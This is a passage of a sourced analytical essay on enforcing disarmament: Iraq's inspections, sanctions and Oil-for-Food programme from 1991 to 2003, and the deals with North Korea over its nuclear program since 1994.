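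Coe and Vaynman think Saddam obstructed inspectors to protect himself. Almost all the blocked inspections they examined involved the palaces, the Special Security Organization or similar sites. Self-protection best explains the confrontations of 1996 to 1998, while the cheater's dilemma better explains the false declarations before Kamel's defection. Neither fully explains the first months after the war. Some of the concealment then was an ordinary violation, since Saddam ordered work on centrifuges to resume and Obeidi believed he was hiding equipment to restart the nuclear program later.

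### Disarmed but unable to prove it

The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons program, and Russia kept its missile. Iraq, by contrast, largely disarmed as the enforcers wanted, but they did not know that it had.

UNSCOM estimated how many weapons Iraq had made or bought, subtracted those that Iraq had used or that inspectors had seen destroyed, and asked Iraq about the rest. For instance, Iraq said that 550 shells filled with mustard agent had been destroyed in the 1991 war, but it had provided no evidence, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. UNSCOM also could not verify the destruction of seven Iraqi-made missiles. Such gaps in the count could mean a hidden stockpile or a bookkeeping error, and no search of a country the size of Iraq could rule out a stockpile. Most of these questions would not have arisen if Iraq had destroyed its weapons in front of inspectors in 1991.

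Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors with enough access could have settled the matter, as the Iraq Survey Group later did. But the Group worked after Saddam had fallen, when the Americans held his files and his scientists were free of his police. UNSCOM could not have obtained those conditions from Saddam, however many inspectors it sent. By 1998, watching Iraq's factories for new production probably offered more security than searching for the last of the old weapons. Iraq had accepted this long-term monitoring in November 1993, but the monitoring ended with the rest of the inspections in December 1998.

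## Keeping sanctions in force and deciding when to lift them: Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The UN sanctions stayed in place when the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. The Security Council had banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, and kept the ban after the war to make Iraq disarm. By the late 1990s, Iraq was evading the sanctions on a large scale, and several Council members wanted to ease them. Saddam Hussein also had little reason to think that further disarmament would bring relief.

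### The bargain in Resolution 687

Resolution 687 set different conditions for lifting the bans on Iraq's exports and on sales to Iraq. Under paragraph 22, the ban on exports, which were mainly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had met its disarmament obligations and approved a fund to compensate victims of the invasion. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban on sales to Iraq every 60 days in light of Iraq's "policies and practices", including its compliance with all other relevant resolutions. A separate arms embargo would last until the Council decided otherwise.

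None of these bans had an expiry date, and relief required the Council's agreement, so any permanent member could keep them in force with its veto. The resolution also did not specify how much proof of disarmament would be enough. By 1995 Council members were disputing how to read the two paragraphs (MERIP 1995). The United States and Britain insisted that Iraq disarm completely before it got any relief, while France and Russia wanted to reward partial compliance. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, called this ambiguity "the fatal flaw" in the resolution.

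### How Washington changed the terms

When Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, Russia and France proposed a Council statement that would merely take note of it. The United States and Britain blocked the statement, according to the sanctions scholars Lopez and Cortright (2004) in *Foreign Affairs*. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, had encouraged Iraq to expect some easing of sanctions in return for monitoring, but now had to tell the Iraqis that they would get full relief or none.

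In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations (Albright 1997, *Policy Speech on Iraq*). She said Iraq had to prove its "peaceful intentions" by complying with every Security Council resolution, but she thought Saddam's intentions would "never be peaceful". She added that a change of government in Baghdad could lead to a change in American policy.

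Iraq's ambassador replied the next day, quoting paragraph 22 of the resolution in his *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*. He was right about the oil ban, which the resolution tied to disarmament and the compensation fund. Albright's broader test had a basis in paragraph 21, but only for sales to Iraq. The legal argument helped Iraq little because the United States could veto relief for any reason. In February 1998, after Kofi Annan had negotiated access to the presidential sites, the State Department said it would block any easing of sanctions even if Iraq kept the agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals*.

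These statements weakened the inspectors' best means of persuasion. In 1995 Ekeus and Duelfer had pressed Iraq to disclose its work on VX by warning that silence would prolong the sanctions. That warning could work only if Iraq believed disclosure might shorten them. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA and later UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, observed that Iraq made concessions on inspections when it saw a chance of sanctions relief.

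But Saddam's distrust predated Albright's speech. In August 1991 he complained in a recorded conversation that he had given up all his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Iraq was still hiding its nuclear and biological programs at the time, so the Council had good reason to give him nothing. By 1997 Iraq had disclosed much more, but American policy still offered no reward for full compliance.

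### Civilian harm and the disputed death toll

Before the sanctions, Iraq imported about 70 percent of its food. Its total imports fell from $7.6 billion in 1990 to about $1 billion a year over the next five years, according to figures from Blix cited by the National Institute for Public Policy. Coalition bombing had also damaged the water, sewage and electricity systems. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites a health ministry estimate that health funding fell by 90 percent during the 1990s. The article also notes that income per head had already fallen by more than half during the war with Iran.

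The Security Council offered in 1991 to let Iraq sell some oil to pay for relief, but Saddam refused such arrangements for five years. People abroad still put much of the blame for Iraqis' hardship on the countries that insisted on the sanctions, partly because of reports that the sanctions were killing hundreds of thousands of children.

One estimate, that sanctions had killed 567,000 children, came from a small 1995 survey in Baghdad for which the Iraqi government supplied the field staff. In May 1996 a television interviewer asked Albright whether the sanctions were worth the deaths of half a million children, and she said they were. During return visits in 1996 and 1997, many mothers did not confirm the deaths recorded in the survey, and interviewers were found to have counted some miscarriages and stillbirths as child deaths, but the correction attracted little notice.

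In 1999 Unicef, the UN children's agency, ran a much larger survey. It supervised the work directly in the Kurdish north, but in the centre and south the government again provided the interviewers. The results for the centre and south indicated that deaths before the age of five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the earlier decline in mortality had continued. Other researchers' estimates varied widely. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* contrasts an estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 extra deaths for those years with another of at most 68,000 for 1991 to 1996.

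After the 2003 invasion, three large surveys again asked Iraqi women about all their births. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) compared the results in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*. In all three surveys, the death rate for the late 1990s was around 40 per 1,000, with only a slight rise around 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam's government rigged the 1999 survey, either during the interviews or when staff entered the data.

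Nobody has documented how the rigging was done. The later surveys may also have missed some deaths, because women tend to leave out those from long ago. The organizers of the 2004 survey suspected this and had every household interviewed again. But such omissions are unlikely to explain a threefold difference that appears in three surveys. The UN lowered its estimates in 2009. In 2010 Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, still used the old rate to defend the invasion.

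The sanctions could have done serious harm without causing a huge rise in deaths. Child mortality fell much faster in neighbouring countries than in Iraq, and sanctions may have slowed Iraq's progress. The surveys cannot separate that effect from the effects of war and Saddam's misrule. But in the 1990s the public believed the false death toll, so governments had to answer for it, and it helped to turn opinion against the sanctions.

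### Oil-for-Food

The Council approved the Oil-for-Food Programme in April 1995, and Iraq began exporting oil under it in December 1996. Buyers paid into a UN-controlled account that Iraq could use only for food, medicine and other approved purposes. In 1998 the Council raised the limit on sales to $5.256 billion every 180 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*. Iraq's imports reached $13.7 billion in 2000, well above their 1990 level.

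Iraq was allowed to choose its own customers and suppliers. The Independent Inquiry Committee, led by former US Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, found in *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) that Iraq at first favoured companies from friendly countries, especially permanent members of the Security Council. Russian companies bought almost a third of the oil, and French companies came second. Iraq also allocated oil to American companies, hoping to soften the US government's attitude, then gave their share to Russian companies when nothing changed.

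Later Iraq also demanded secret payments. From mid-1999 it charged suppliers inflated fees for transport inside the country, and from mid-2000 it added a kickback of about 10 percent on most contracts. Suppliers often raised their prices to cover the kickback, so the money came out of the relief account. From late 2000 Iraq collected a surcharge of 10 to 30 cents on each barrel of oil, mostly through bank accounts in Jordan and Lebanon.

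| Source of illicit income | Volcker inquiry's estimate |
|---|---|
| Oil smuggled outside the programme | $10.99 billion |
| Kickbacks described as after-sales service | $1.02 billion |
| Inland transport fees | $0.53 billion |
| Oil surcharges | $0.23 billion |

The inquiry linked surcharges to the contracts of 139 companies and kickbacks to those of 2,253. It cautioned that some of these companies may not have known about the payments, because an agent or a later buyer could have made them. Iraq took $1.8 billion through the programme, less than 3 percent of the $64.2 billion in oil it sold under the programme.

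Smuggling earned Iraq six times as much. Thousands of trucks carried goods across its borders with little inspection because UN inspectors were responsible only for oil and goods traded under the programme. The inquiry's September 2005 summary, which ReliefWeb published as *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme*, blamed both the Council and UN officials for poor oversight. It also credited the programme with reversing a food crisis and saving many lives.

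The Council's sanctions committee could stop a violation when its members acted. Some members began approving oil prices only after the sale, which made Iraqi oil less attractive to traders, and Iraq dropped its surcharge on oil sales in late 2002. Stopping the smuggling would have required Iraq's neighbours to give up a profitable trade.

### The Council divides

France and Russia had financial reasons to want the sanctions lifted. According to Duelfer, France wanted access to Iraq's oil and arms markets, and Russia wanted to resume weapons sales and recover $7 billion to $9 billion in old debts. Captured documents describe Iraqi bribes meant to win support in Russia, France and China. But France and Russia had proposed easing the sanctions years before the first Oil-for-Food contract, so Iraq's favours probably strengthened views they already held.

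In December 1999 the Security Council passed Resolution 1284, which created a new inspectorate, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Council also offered to suspend the civilian sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated. China, France and Russia abstained, and Iraq refused to admit the inspectors. The offer was the closest the Council came to a plan for lifting the sanctions in stages, but each renewal would have needed another vote, which the United States could have vetoed.

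Iraq's isolation was also ending in practice. From the autumn of 2000, planes from Russia, France and several Arab countries landed in Baghdad, undermining decade-old restrictions on flights. Iraq and Syria reopened an oil pipeline between them. Saddam, who had first accepted Oil-for-Food reluctantly, came to expect the sanctions to become a "paper tiger" whether or not the Council lifted them.

### Smart sanctions

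Colin Powell, who became US secretary of state in 2001, tried to save the sanctions by narrowing them. Under the "smart sanctions" that the Council adopted in May 2002, Iraq could import civilian goods freely. The arms embargo stayed, and officials reviewed items with possible military uses. To win support, the United States released Russian, Chinese and French contracts it had been holding up.

Lopez and Cortright argue that the reform restored agreement in the Council and could have contained Iraq indefinitely. They were answering Kenneth Pollack, an American analyst who had argued in *The Atlantic Monthly* in January 2004 that containment would not have lasted much longer. The new rules were in force for only ten months before the invasion, so neither side can prove its case. The rules did restore political support for the sanctions, because members who had objected to civilian suffering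 could now back an arms embargo. They did much less to limit Iraq's income. The Syrian pipeline stayed open, and Lopez and Cortright themselves listed it among the gaps that still needed closing. Smart sanctions were also easier to sustain, but they did not clarify how Iraq could get them lifted.

### Resolution 1441 and the decision for war

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush feared that Iraq might give weapons to terrorists, and in 2002 he threatened to invade. That November the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441. The resolution found Iraq in material breach, gave it "a final opportunity" to comply, demanded a complete declaration and warned of "serious consequences". Inspectors from UNMOVIC and the IAEA were in Iraq within weeks, after sanctions alone had failed for almost four years to bring inspectors back.

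Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages. In January 2003 Blix told the Council that it did not answer major questions about VX, anthrax and chemical bombs, and that inspectors had found some undeclared chemical rockets. UNMOVIC also determined that a new missile, the Al Samoud II, could fly about 30 kilometres beyond the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq agreed to destroy the missiles and was still destroying them when the war began.

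The nuclear findings were clearer. Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had resumed nuclear weapons work. His inspectors judged that documents about an alleged uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. They also rejected the American claim that the aluminium tubes Iraq had sought were for centrifuges.

Council members drew opposite conclusions from these reports. The United States and Britain treated the unanswered questions as proof that Iraq had failed to take its last chance. France and Russia thought the inspections were working and should continue. Resolution 1441 had warned Iraq of "serious consequences" without settling whether they required another Council vote. The United States, Britain and Spain sought a second resolution in March but withdrew the draft when France said it would vote no. The inspectors left on March 18, and the invasion began two days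 later. In May, with Saddam gone, the Council lifted the civilian sanctions.

### Too little force, too much, or no way out

Duelfer believed that the Council could not make Iraq comply without sanctions or a military threat, and that its members could not sustain the will for either. The return of the inspectors supports his view that pressure was needed to get access, and a larger threat in 1998 might have kept UNSCOM in the country. But by 2003 the inspectors had access and were still asking about weapons that Iraq had secretly destroyed in 1991, and Iraq could not have produced the missing records even under a greater threat of force.

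The invasion settled what weapons Iraq had, at a cost that the National Institute for Public Policy calls "enormous". The threat of invasion had been more useful than the war, because it brought in inspectors who were reducing the uncertainty about the nuclear program and overseeing the destruction of banned missiles. Keeping an army in the Gulf while inspections continued would have been expensive, but much less expensive than an occupation.

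The lack of a credible way to end the sanctions best explains the failure between 1995 and 1998, when Iraq had given up most of what it was hiding and expected no reward for giving up the rest. It does not explain why Iraq lied in 1991, when paragraph 22 still offered relief for disarmament and no inspector had yet caught Iraq cheating. The United States was understandably reluctant to lift the oil ban, because if Saddam had then restarted his weapons programs, France, Russia or China could have vetoed the ban's return. A rule that restored the sanctions automatically would have made relief less risky for Washington, which would have given Baghdad more reason to believe the promise of relief.

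### Did the sanctions work?

Lopez and Cortright point out that Iraq never rebuilt its weapons programs. They cite State Department estimates that its military spending fell from over $15 billion in 1989 to less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. A multinational naval force searched more than 12,000 ships, and governments intercepted missile parts and other equipment. Ekeus said sanctions sustained his inspections "almost for the whole time". Dobbins (2004), in *'Oil for Food' Worked*, credits the program with feeding Iraqis while preventing rearmament.

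The sanctions succeeded in denying Saddam weapons, even though he had more than $12 billion in illicit income and no inspectors watched him for four years. Much of the money went to his army, security services and palaces. He may also have been waiting for sanctions to end, since the Iraq Survey Group concluded that he meant to resume chemical weapons work once they did. If so, the hope of relief helped restrain him, and American officials were undermining that hope.

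The harm sanctions did to Iraqis is harder to measure than either side once thought. In a 2004 article, Lopez and Cortright accepted that sanctions had contributed to hundreds of thousands of preventable child deaths, a number that the later surveys do not support. In *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq* (1999), they had argued that the harm to Iraqis and to the UN far outweighed the remaining gains. The two articles are compatible if the gains came mostly from the arms embargo and UN control of Iraq's oil money, and the harm came mostly from the collapse of civilian trade.

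The timing suggests that the sanctions hurt civilians more than was necessary to keep Iraq from rearming. Civilians suffered most before 1997, when Iraq could export almost no oil. That pressure helped win Iraq's consent to monitoring in 1993, but after 1997 civilian imports recovered strongly and Iraq still did not rearm. If Saddam had accepted the Security Council's first offer of controlled oil sales in 1991, the sanctions could probably have contained him with much less harm to Iraqi civilians.

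## Trading benefits for compliance: North Korea since 1994

Iraq never got a believable promise that the Security Council would lift sanctions once it had disarmed. With North Korea, the United States and its partners relied much more on rewards, offering fuel, nuclear power stations and better relations in return for steps toward disarmament. The first deal stopped North Korea from making plutonium for eight years, but both sides fell behind on their promises, and North Korea secretly bought equipment for a second way to make a bomb. Since that deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea has built dozens of nuclear weapons.

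### The plutonium that did not match

According to the Nautilus Institute's *Policy Forum 10-055*, North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 because the Soviet Union required this before it would consider supplying nuclear power stations. The power stations never came. The treaty gave North Korea 18 months to accept IAEA inspections, but North Korea took more than six years.

Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically. In May 1992 North Korea declared a small working reactor at Yongbyon, a reprocessing plant and two much larger reactors under construction. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it in a single operation in 1990. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, reports that the IAEA's tests contradicted this. Plutonium should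 match the waste from its separation, but the samples did not, and the analysis pointed to several operations. The undeclared plutonium could have amounted to grams or kilograms.

American satellite images showed two undeclared buildings of the kind used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had tried to disguise them by planting trees. Samples from the buildings could have shown how much plutonium was missing, but North Korea said the sites were military and kept the inspectors out. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, demanded a "special inspection", which the agency may request at undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and on March 12 it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

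In a document for the 1995 NPT conference, published by the United Nations (1995), North Korea said that waste from an early experiment explained the mismatch. It also complained that Blix had demanded the inspection one day after his team returned to Vienna, before the team had redone its calculations. Blix may have moved quickly, but the obvious way for North Korea to prove him wrong was to let inspectors visit the two buildings.

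The IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement on April 1, 1993. The Security Council merely invited North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In May 1994, North Korea removed the fuel from the small reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer tell whether it was the original fuel, as North Korea claimed, or whether an earlier load had been used to make plutonium.

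The United States proposed UN sanctions that June, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. President Bill Clinton's administration also considered military action, but feared hundreds of thousands of casualties. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, the administration had few allies even for economic sanctions. The crisis eased when former US president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and returned with the outline of a deal.

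### What the Agreed Framework traded

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on October 21, 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants at once and eventually dismantle them. The United States agreed to supply heavy fuel oil to replace the lost energy and to organize a consortium to build two light-water reactors, a type less useful for making weapons material. The consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), expected the reactors to cost about $4 billion, with South Korea paying more than half.

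North Korea had to satisfy the IAEA about its past plutonium production only after much of the reactor project was complete, but before the key nuclear parts arrived. This gave each side something to withhold, but it delayed access to the suspected waste stores for at least five years. Fischer explains that Washington could tolerate not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, but could not accept the production of more. The freeze went further than the NPT, which lets a member separate plutonium if it declares the work and admits inspectors.

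| Promise | What had happened by late 2002 |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its plutonium plants | It kept them frozen, and IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to confirm it |
| The United States arranges 150,000 tons of oil by October 1995, then 500,000 tons a year | KEDO delivered nearly all of it, often months late |
| A consortium builds two reactors by a target date of 2003 | KEDO poured the first reactor's concrete in August 2002 and never finished either one |
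| Both sides ease trade restrictions and move toward diplomatic relations | Washington lifted some sanctions, but neither side opened an office in the other's capital |
| North Korea lets the IAEA verify its past plutonium before key reactor parts arrive | It would not discuss the agency's plan for the work |
| North Korea carries out its 1992 agreement with South Korea, which banned enriching uranium | It secretly bought enrichment equipment |

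Power stations burning coal or oil would have been cheaper than nuclear reactors, quicker to build and easier to connect to North Korea's grid. Lawrence (2020), in *Normalization by Other Means*, argues that the two sides chose reactors because they needed a commitment that would last. Washington was negotiating mainly because of North Korea's plutonium, so North Korea had reason to fear that American promises would lapse once the plutonium was gone. Light-water reactors would have needed foreign fuel and help for as long as they ran. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, told Lawrence that the idea was to "hardwire us all in". But choosing reactors also made the deal depend on a construction project lasting about ten years.

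### Which steps came late

Republicans opposed to the deal won control of Congress weeks after it was signed. Clinton had not asked the Senate to approve the agreement and paid for the first steps from emergency funds. *Will North Korea denuclearize after the Singapore Summit?* (Aoki, 2018) reports that some members of Congress held up later funding partly because they resented being bypassed.

Oil deliveries therefore came in bursts. KEDO sent nothing in four of the six months from November 1995 to April 1996, and it took 15 months to deliver the next year's 500,000 tons. By November 2002 it had shipped about 3.6 million tons, close to the full amount due. The United States fell further short on its promises to improve trade and diplomatic relations. In January 1995 it lifted a few minor sanctions but kept most of the important ones, although North Korea was fully complying with the agreement.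 North Korea complained that the steps were symbolic. Aoki suggests that vague promises like these were the easiest to neglect, because a missed oil shipment would have brought quick retaliation.

The reactors fell furthest behind schedule. By 1997 the two sides had agreed on only five of the 14 detailed protocols they needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*. North Korea caused some of the delay. In September 1996 one of its submarines ran aground while landing agents in South Korea, and the South suspended its part of the project for months. Full construction began only in February 2000.

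North Korea was also stalling on inspections. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) counts 17 rounds of technical talks with no progress on the main questions. In September 2000 the agency said it would need three to four years to check North Korea's original declaration. KEDO planned to deliver the first key reactor parts in mid-2005, so the checks had to begin between mid-2001 and mid-2002 to keep the delivery on schedule. North Korea could complain that the reactors were already years late, but Washington could respond that the stalling on inspections was about to delay them further.

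### The enrichment evidence and the collapse

Uranium can also fuel a bomb if it is enriched, usually by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. Centrifuges fit inside ordinary buildings and are much harder to spot than a reactor. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment because the negotiators considered plutonium the urgent danger and did not want to include promises they could not verify.

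North Korea was still not free to enrich uranium secretly. The framework committed it to carrying out its 1992 agreement with South Korea, which banned enrichment plants, and to remaining in the NPT, which required it to declare any such plants. Gallucci also told Congress in December 1994 that Washington would treat enrichment as a breach.

In the summer of 2002, the CIA concluded that North Korea was working toward a large enrichment plant. It did not know whether or where North Korea had assembled the parts it had bought. James Kelly, a senior State Department official, confronted the North Koreans in Pyongyang that October, and the Americans took one official's reply as an admission. North Korea denied for years afterwards that it had an enrichment program. On November 14, 2002, KEDO decided to stop the oil shipments starting in December.

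In December North Korea ended the freeze, cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors to leave. On January 10, 2003, it said it would quit the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it had served all but one day of it in 1993. China kept the Security Council from considering whether the withdrawal was legal.

North Korea then separated plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods that inspectors had been guarding since the 1990s. In January 2004 it showed some of the plutonium, in a sealed glass jar, to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, who held the jar. Hecker and Serbin, in *Hinge Points* (2023), call the decision to end the Agreed Framework disastrous.

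Critics of the US response in 2002 have a strong case. The United States stopped oil shipments to punish an enrichment effort of unknown size, and North Korea predictably restarted a plutonium program whose size was well known. Some US officials wanted the agreement to collapse. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, later called the enrichment finding "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework".

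But Washington could not have ignored the finding. It might have suspended work on the power reactors, which were the larger reward, and kept delivering oil while the plutonium stayed frozen. Even that would have been hard to get through Congress, which had disliked paying for the oil even when North Korea seemed to be complying.

### The Six-Party Talks

President George W. Bush refused another two-sided deal and wanted North Korea's neighbours to share the work of enforcing one. China, Japan, Russia and South Korea joined the United States and North Korea in the Six-Party Talks, which opened in August 2003. On September 19, 2005, all six issued a Joint Statement in which North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and programs and return to the NPT soon. The others offered energy and trade, and the United States said it had no intention of attacking. The parties agreed to proceed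 on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action".

In the statement, the parties agreed to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time", without settling whether that would be before or after North Korea disarmed. The American delegation announced that it meant after, and North Korea replied that it wanted the reactor first. Hecker and Serbin count the American announcement as another turning point, because it took back part of the deal as soon as the parties had made it.

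Four days before the statement, the US Treasury had named Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macao, as a money-laundering concern, which led to a freeze on about $25 million in North Korean funds. Other banks then avoided North Korean business for fear of losing access to the dollar. The measure hurt North Korea more than most sanctions did. American officials defended it as ordinary law enforcement, but even if it was, the timing was poor because it gave North Korea a reason to stay away from the nuclear talks.

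North Korea launched seven ballistic missiles in July 2006 and tested its first nuclear device that October. The explosion was much weaker than the four kilotons North Korea had announced. The Security Council passed its first sanctions resolution on North Korea after the missile launches, more than 13 years after the IAEA first reported a violation. It strengthened the sanctions after the nuclear test.

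Washington also became more willing to bargain. In February 2007 North Korea agreed to disable its plants at Yongbyon and declare all its nuclear programs in return for the equivalent of a million tons of oil. By June it had its $25 million back. Time's *Better Than Nothing* observed that the United States was back in the position Bush had criticized Clinton for, except that North Korea now had more nuclear material.

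"Disabling" meant making the plants hard to restart, for instance by removing equipment. Hecker inspected the work on visits in 2007 and 2008 and judged it serious, but thought North Korea could undo it in less than a year. The other governments also fell short, delivering about three-quarters of the promised energy aid by March 2009.

### The dispute over verification

In June 2008, six months late, North Korea gave a fuller account of its plutonium. The United States had agreed to let North Korea leave out uranium enrichment for the time being. American officials later found traces of enriched uranium on the documents, according to two former officials cited by the National Institute for Public Policy.

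The Bush administration then asked for a verification plan before it would take North Korea off its list of states that sponsor terrorism. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, acknowledged that this moved up a step the parties had expected to take in the next phase. Washington also wanted access to sites North Korea had not declared. North Korea stopped disabling its plants in August and threatened to restore them. The United States took North Korea off the list in October, after a verbal understanding on inspections, but Pyongyang would not put the main American demands in writing.

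The American demand was reasonable in substance, since a list of declared plants does not reveal hidden ones. Aoki blames the demand's early timing mainly on pressure from opponents of the talks, including Vice President Dick Cheney. If the United States had waited, the disabling work might have been completed, but North Korea probably would not have accepted the inspections, because it had resisted every demand to look beyond its declared sites since 1992. Kim Jong Il, its leader, also had a stroke that August. Hecker and Serbin think his government had decided by the autumn to put the weapons program ahead of diplomacy.

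On April 5, 2009, North Korea attempted to launch a satellite, using technology that is also used in long-range missiles. The day after the Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea quit the talks. It also expelled the inspectors and, in May, tested a second nuclear device. In 2010 it showed Hecker a modern plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. The visit settled whether North Korea could enrich uranium, but did not reveal how far the program had got by 2002.

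### Two later attempts

In the "Leap Day Deal" of February 29, 2012, North Korea promised to stop enriching uranium at Yongbyon, let inspectors return and suspend its nuclear and long-range missile tests. The United States promised food aid. Within weeks, North Korea announced another satellite launch, claiming that the deal did not forbid one, and the Obama administration abandoned the deal. Hecker and Serbin consider this a serious mistake, because the launch added little military danger and North Korea doubled the size of its centrifuge plant over the next couple of years. They are probably right that the launch was less dangerous than the enrichment. But North Korea had broken the deal as the United States understood it, and accepting the launch would have taught North Korea that it could interpret the deal as it liked.

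In 2017, North Korea tested a probable hydrogen bomb and missiles able to reach the US mainland. Kim Jong Un met Donald Trump in Singapore in June 2018 and promised to work toward "complete denuclearization", but the two had no shared definition of the term. At their second meeting, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the UN lifted most of the sanctions it had imposed since 2016. Trump wanted the rest of the program too, and the meeting ended without an agreement. Lifting most of the sanctions would have left the US little to trade for the weapons and hidden plants, but Trump could have offered less sanctions relief in exchange for Yongbyon.

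### Did North Korea always mean to cheat?

Many American officials and analysts believe that North Korea never intended to disarm. Nicholas Eberstadt argues in the Nautilus Institute's *Diplomatic Fantasyland* that North Korea builds weapons openly when it can and secretly when it must, and will promise to stop if offered enough in return. The National Institute for Public Policy adds that Washington repeatedly answered violations with new concessions, which taught North Korea to expect little punishment. The institute cites the false declaration of 1992, the enrichment purchases made during the freeze and the refusal of full inspections under every agreement. North Korea also helped Syria build a plutonium reactor, which Israel bombed in September 2007 while the Six-Party Talks were under way.

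Hecker and Serbin reject this account as misleading. They argue that all three of North Korea's rulers followed a "dual-track" strategy, pursuing better relations with Washington while keeping a weapons program in case diplomacy failed, and that better American decisions in 2002, 2005, 2012 and 2019 could have favoured diplomacy. *The U.S., North Korea, and Nuclear Diplomacy*, published by the NCNK, an American group that promotes engagement, describes a similar view in which the program served mainly as a bargaining chip in its early years. Hecker and Serbin also fault North Korea, which they say sometimes sped up its weapons work before diplomacy had a fair chance.

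Much of the known evidence fits both accounts. A government that meant to cheat from the start would buy centrifuges secretly, but so would one that doubted American promises and wanted insurance. The dates of the orders would help show which account is right. If North Korea ordered equipment for a full-sized plant in 1995, before the oil deliveries and reactor construction had fallen far behind schedule, the purchase would look like part of an original plan to cheat. An order placed around 2000 would fit the insurance explanation better.

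Internal records would be more useful still, but none comparable to those from the Soviet Union and Iraq have come out of North Korea. Politburo papers showed what Soviet leaders knew about their biological weapons program, and Saddam Hussein's recordings revealed why he obstructed inspectors.

Aoki proposes a test in which the United States would deliver everything it had promised on time and see whether North Korea did the same. If North Korea had refused to admit inspectors after the reactors arrived on schedule, that would have been strong evidence of bad faith, but in 2002 neither side had reached that point. The drawback is that a government that means to cheat would keep the benefits it had already received.

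However, the freeze was worth the roughly $2.4 billion that KEDO's three main funders had spent by the end of 2005, even if North Korea meant to cheat from the start. The smaller of the two reactors under construction in 1994 was due to be finished the next year and could have made enough plutonium for five to ten bombs a year. Had it run at that rate from 1996 to 2002, North Korea would have had material for 35 to 70 bombs. North Korea never finished the reactor, even after the freeze ended.

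The case against concessions is stronger for the later talks. By 2007 North Korea had tested a bomb and used the plants at Yongbyon to produce much of the plutonium it needed, and it could quickly reverse the disabling of those plants. The 2007 agreement still slowed production, but it offered less than the 1994 agreement that Washington had abandoned.

### Enforcement once the weapon exists

North Korea's nuclear weapons made it more dangerous for an enforcer to threaten force. In 1994, attacking Yongbyon risked a terrible conventional war. After 2006 it also risked a nuclear war, at first in South Korea or Japan and by 2017 possibly in the United States. Economic penalties did not carry the same danger, but North Korea now had more to lose by giving in to them.

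North Korea's program had also become harder to verify and reverse. The Agreed Framework froze a few large buildings in known places, where a camera or a seal could confirm that nobody was using them. Warheads and enriched uranium can be moved, and nobody outside the country knows how much North Korea has made. If it declared 50 warheads, inspectors could count 50 without knowing whether another 20 were hidden in a tunnel. Even after complete disarmament, North Korea would still have engineers who had built and tested six devices, much as an AI developer would keep what it had learned from a forbidden model after deleting it.

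A country that gives up finished weapons must also trust its enemies more than a country that stops before building any does. Libya surrendered its early nuclear program in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya had been tricked into disarming. A US president can promise not to attack North Korea but cannot bind the next president to that promise.

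Partial limits become harder to accept politically just when they are the most that enforcers are likely to get. South Korea refuses to recognize the North as a nuclear-armed state, and an agreement to cap the North's arsenal at its present size could look like recognition. Demanding full disarmament first avoids that problem but leaves production unrestricted in the meantime.

### Why China would not press harder

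More than 90 percent of North Korea's trade is with China, according to the National Institute for Public Policy. No other government could do as much damage to the North Korean economy. Chinese leaders disliked the nuclear tests, which risked war and gave the United States a reason to strengthen its missile defences in the region. But the weapons chiefly threatened South Korea, Japan and the United States.

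The collapse of the North Korean state would have threatened China. Refugees could have crossed the border in large numbers, the weapons might have ended up under nobody's control, and a reunited Korea allied with Washington could have brought American troops to China's frontier. China therefore supported sanctions that punished the weapons program but resisted any that might bring down the government. China also had less at stake in disarming North Korea than Kim had in keeping the weapons.

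The institute suggests that a serious threat to withdraw Chinese support might have made North Korea disarm, but admits nobody has tested this. The threat would have been hard to believe, because carrying it out could have caused the collapse that China feared. Hecker, who consulted Chinese officials and experts for years, came to think Washington was foolish to expect China to solve the problem.

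### UN sanctions and the Russian veto

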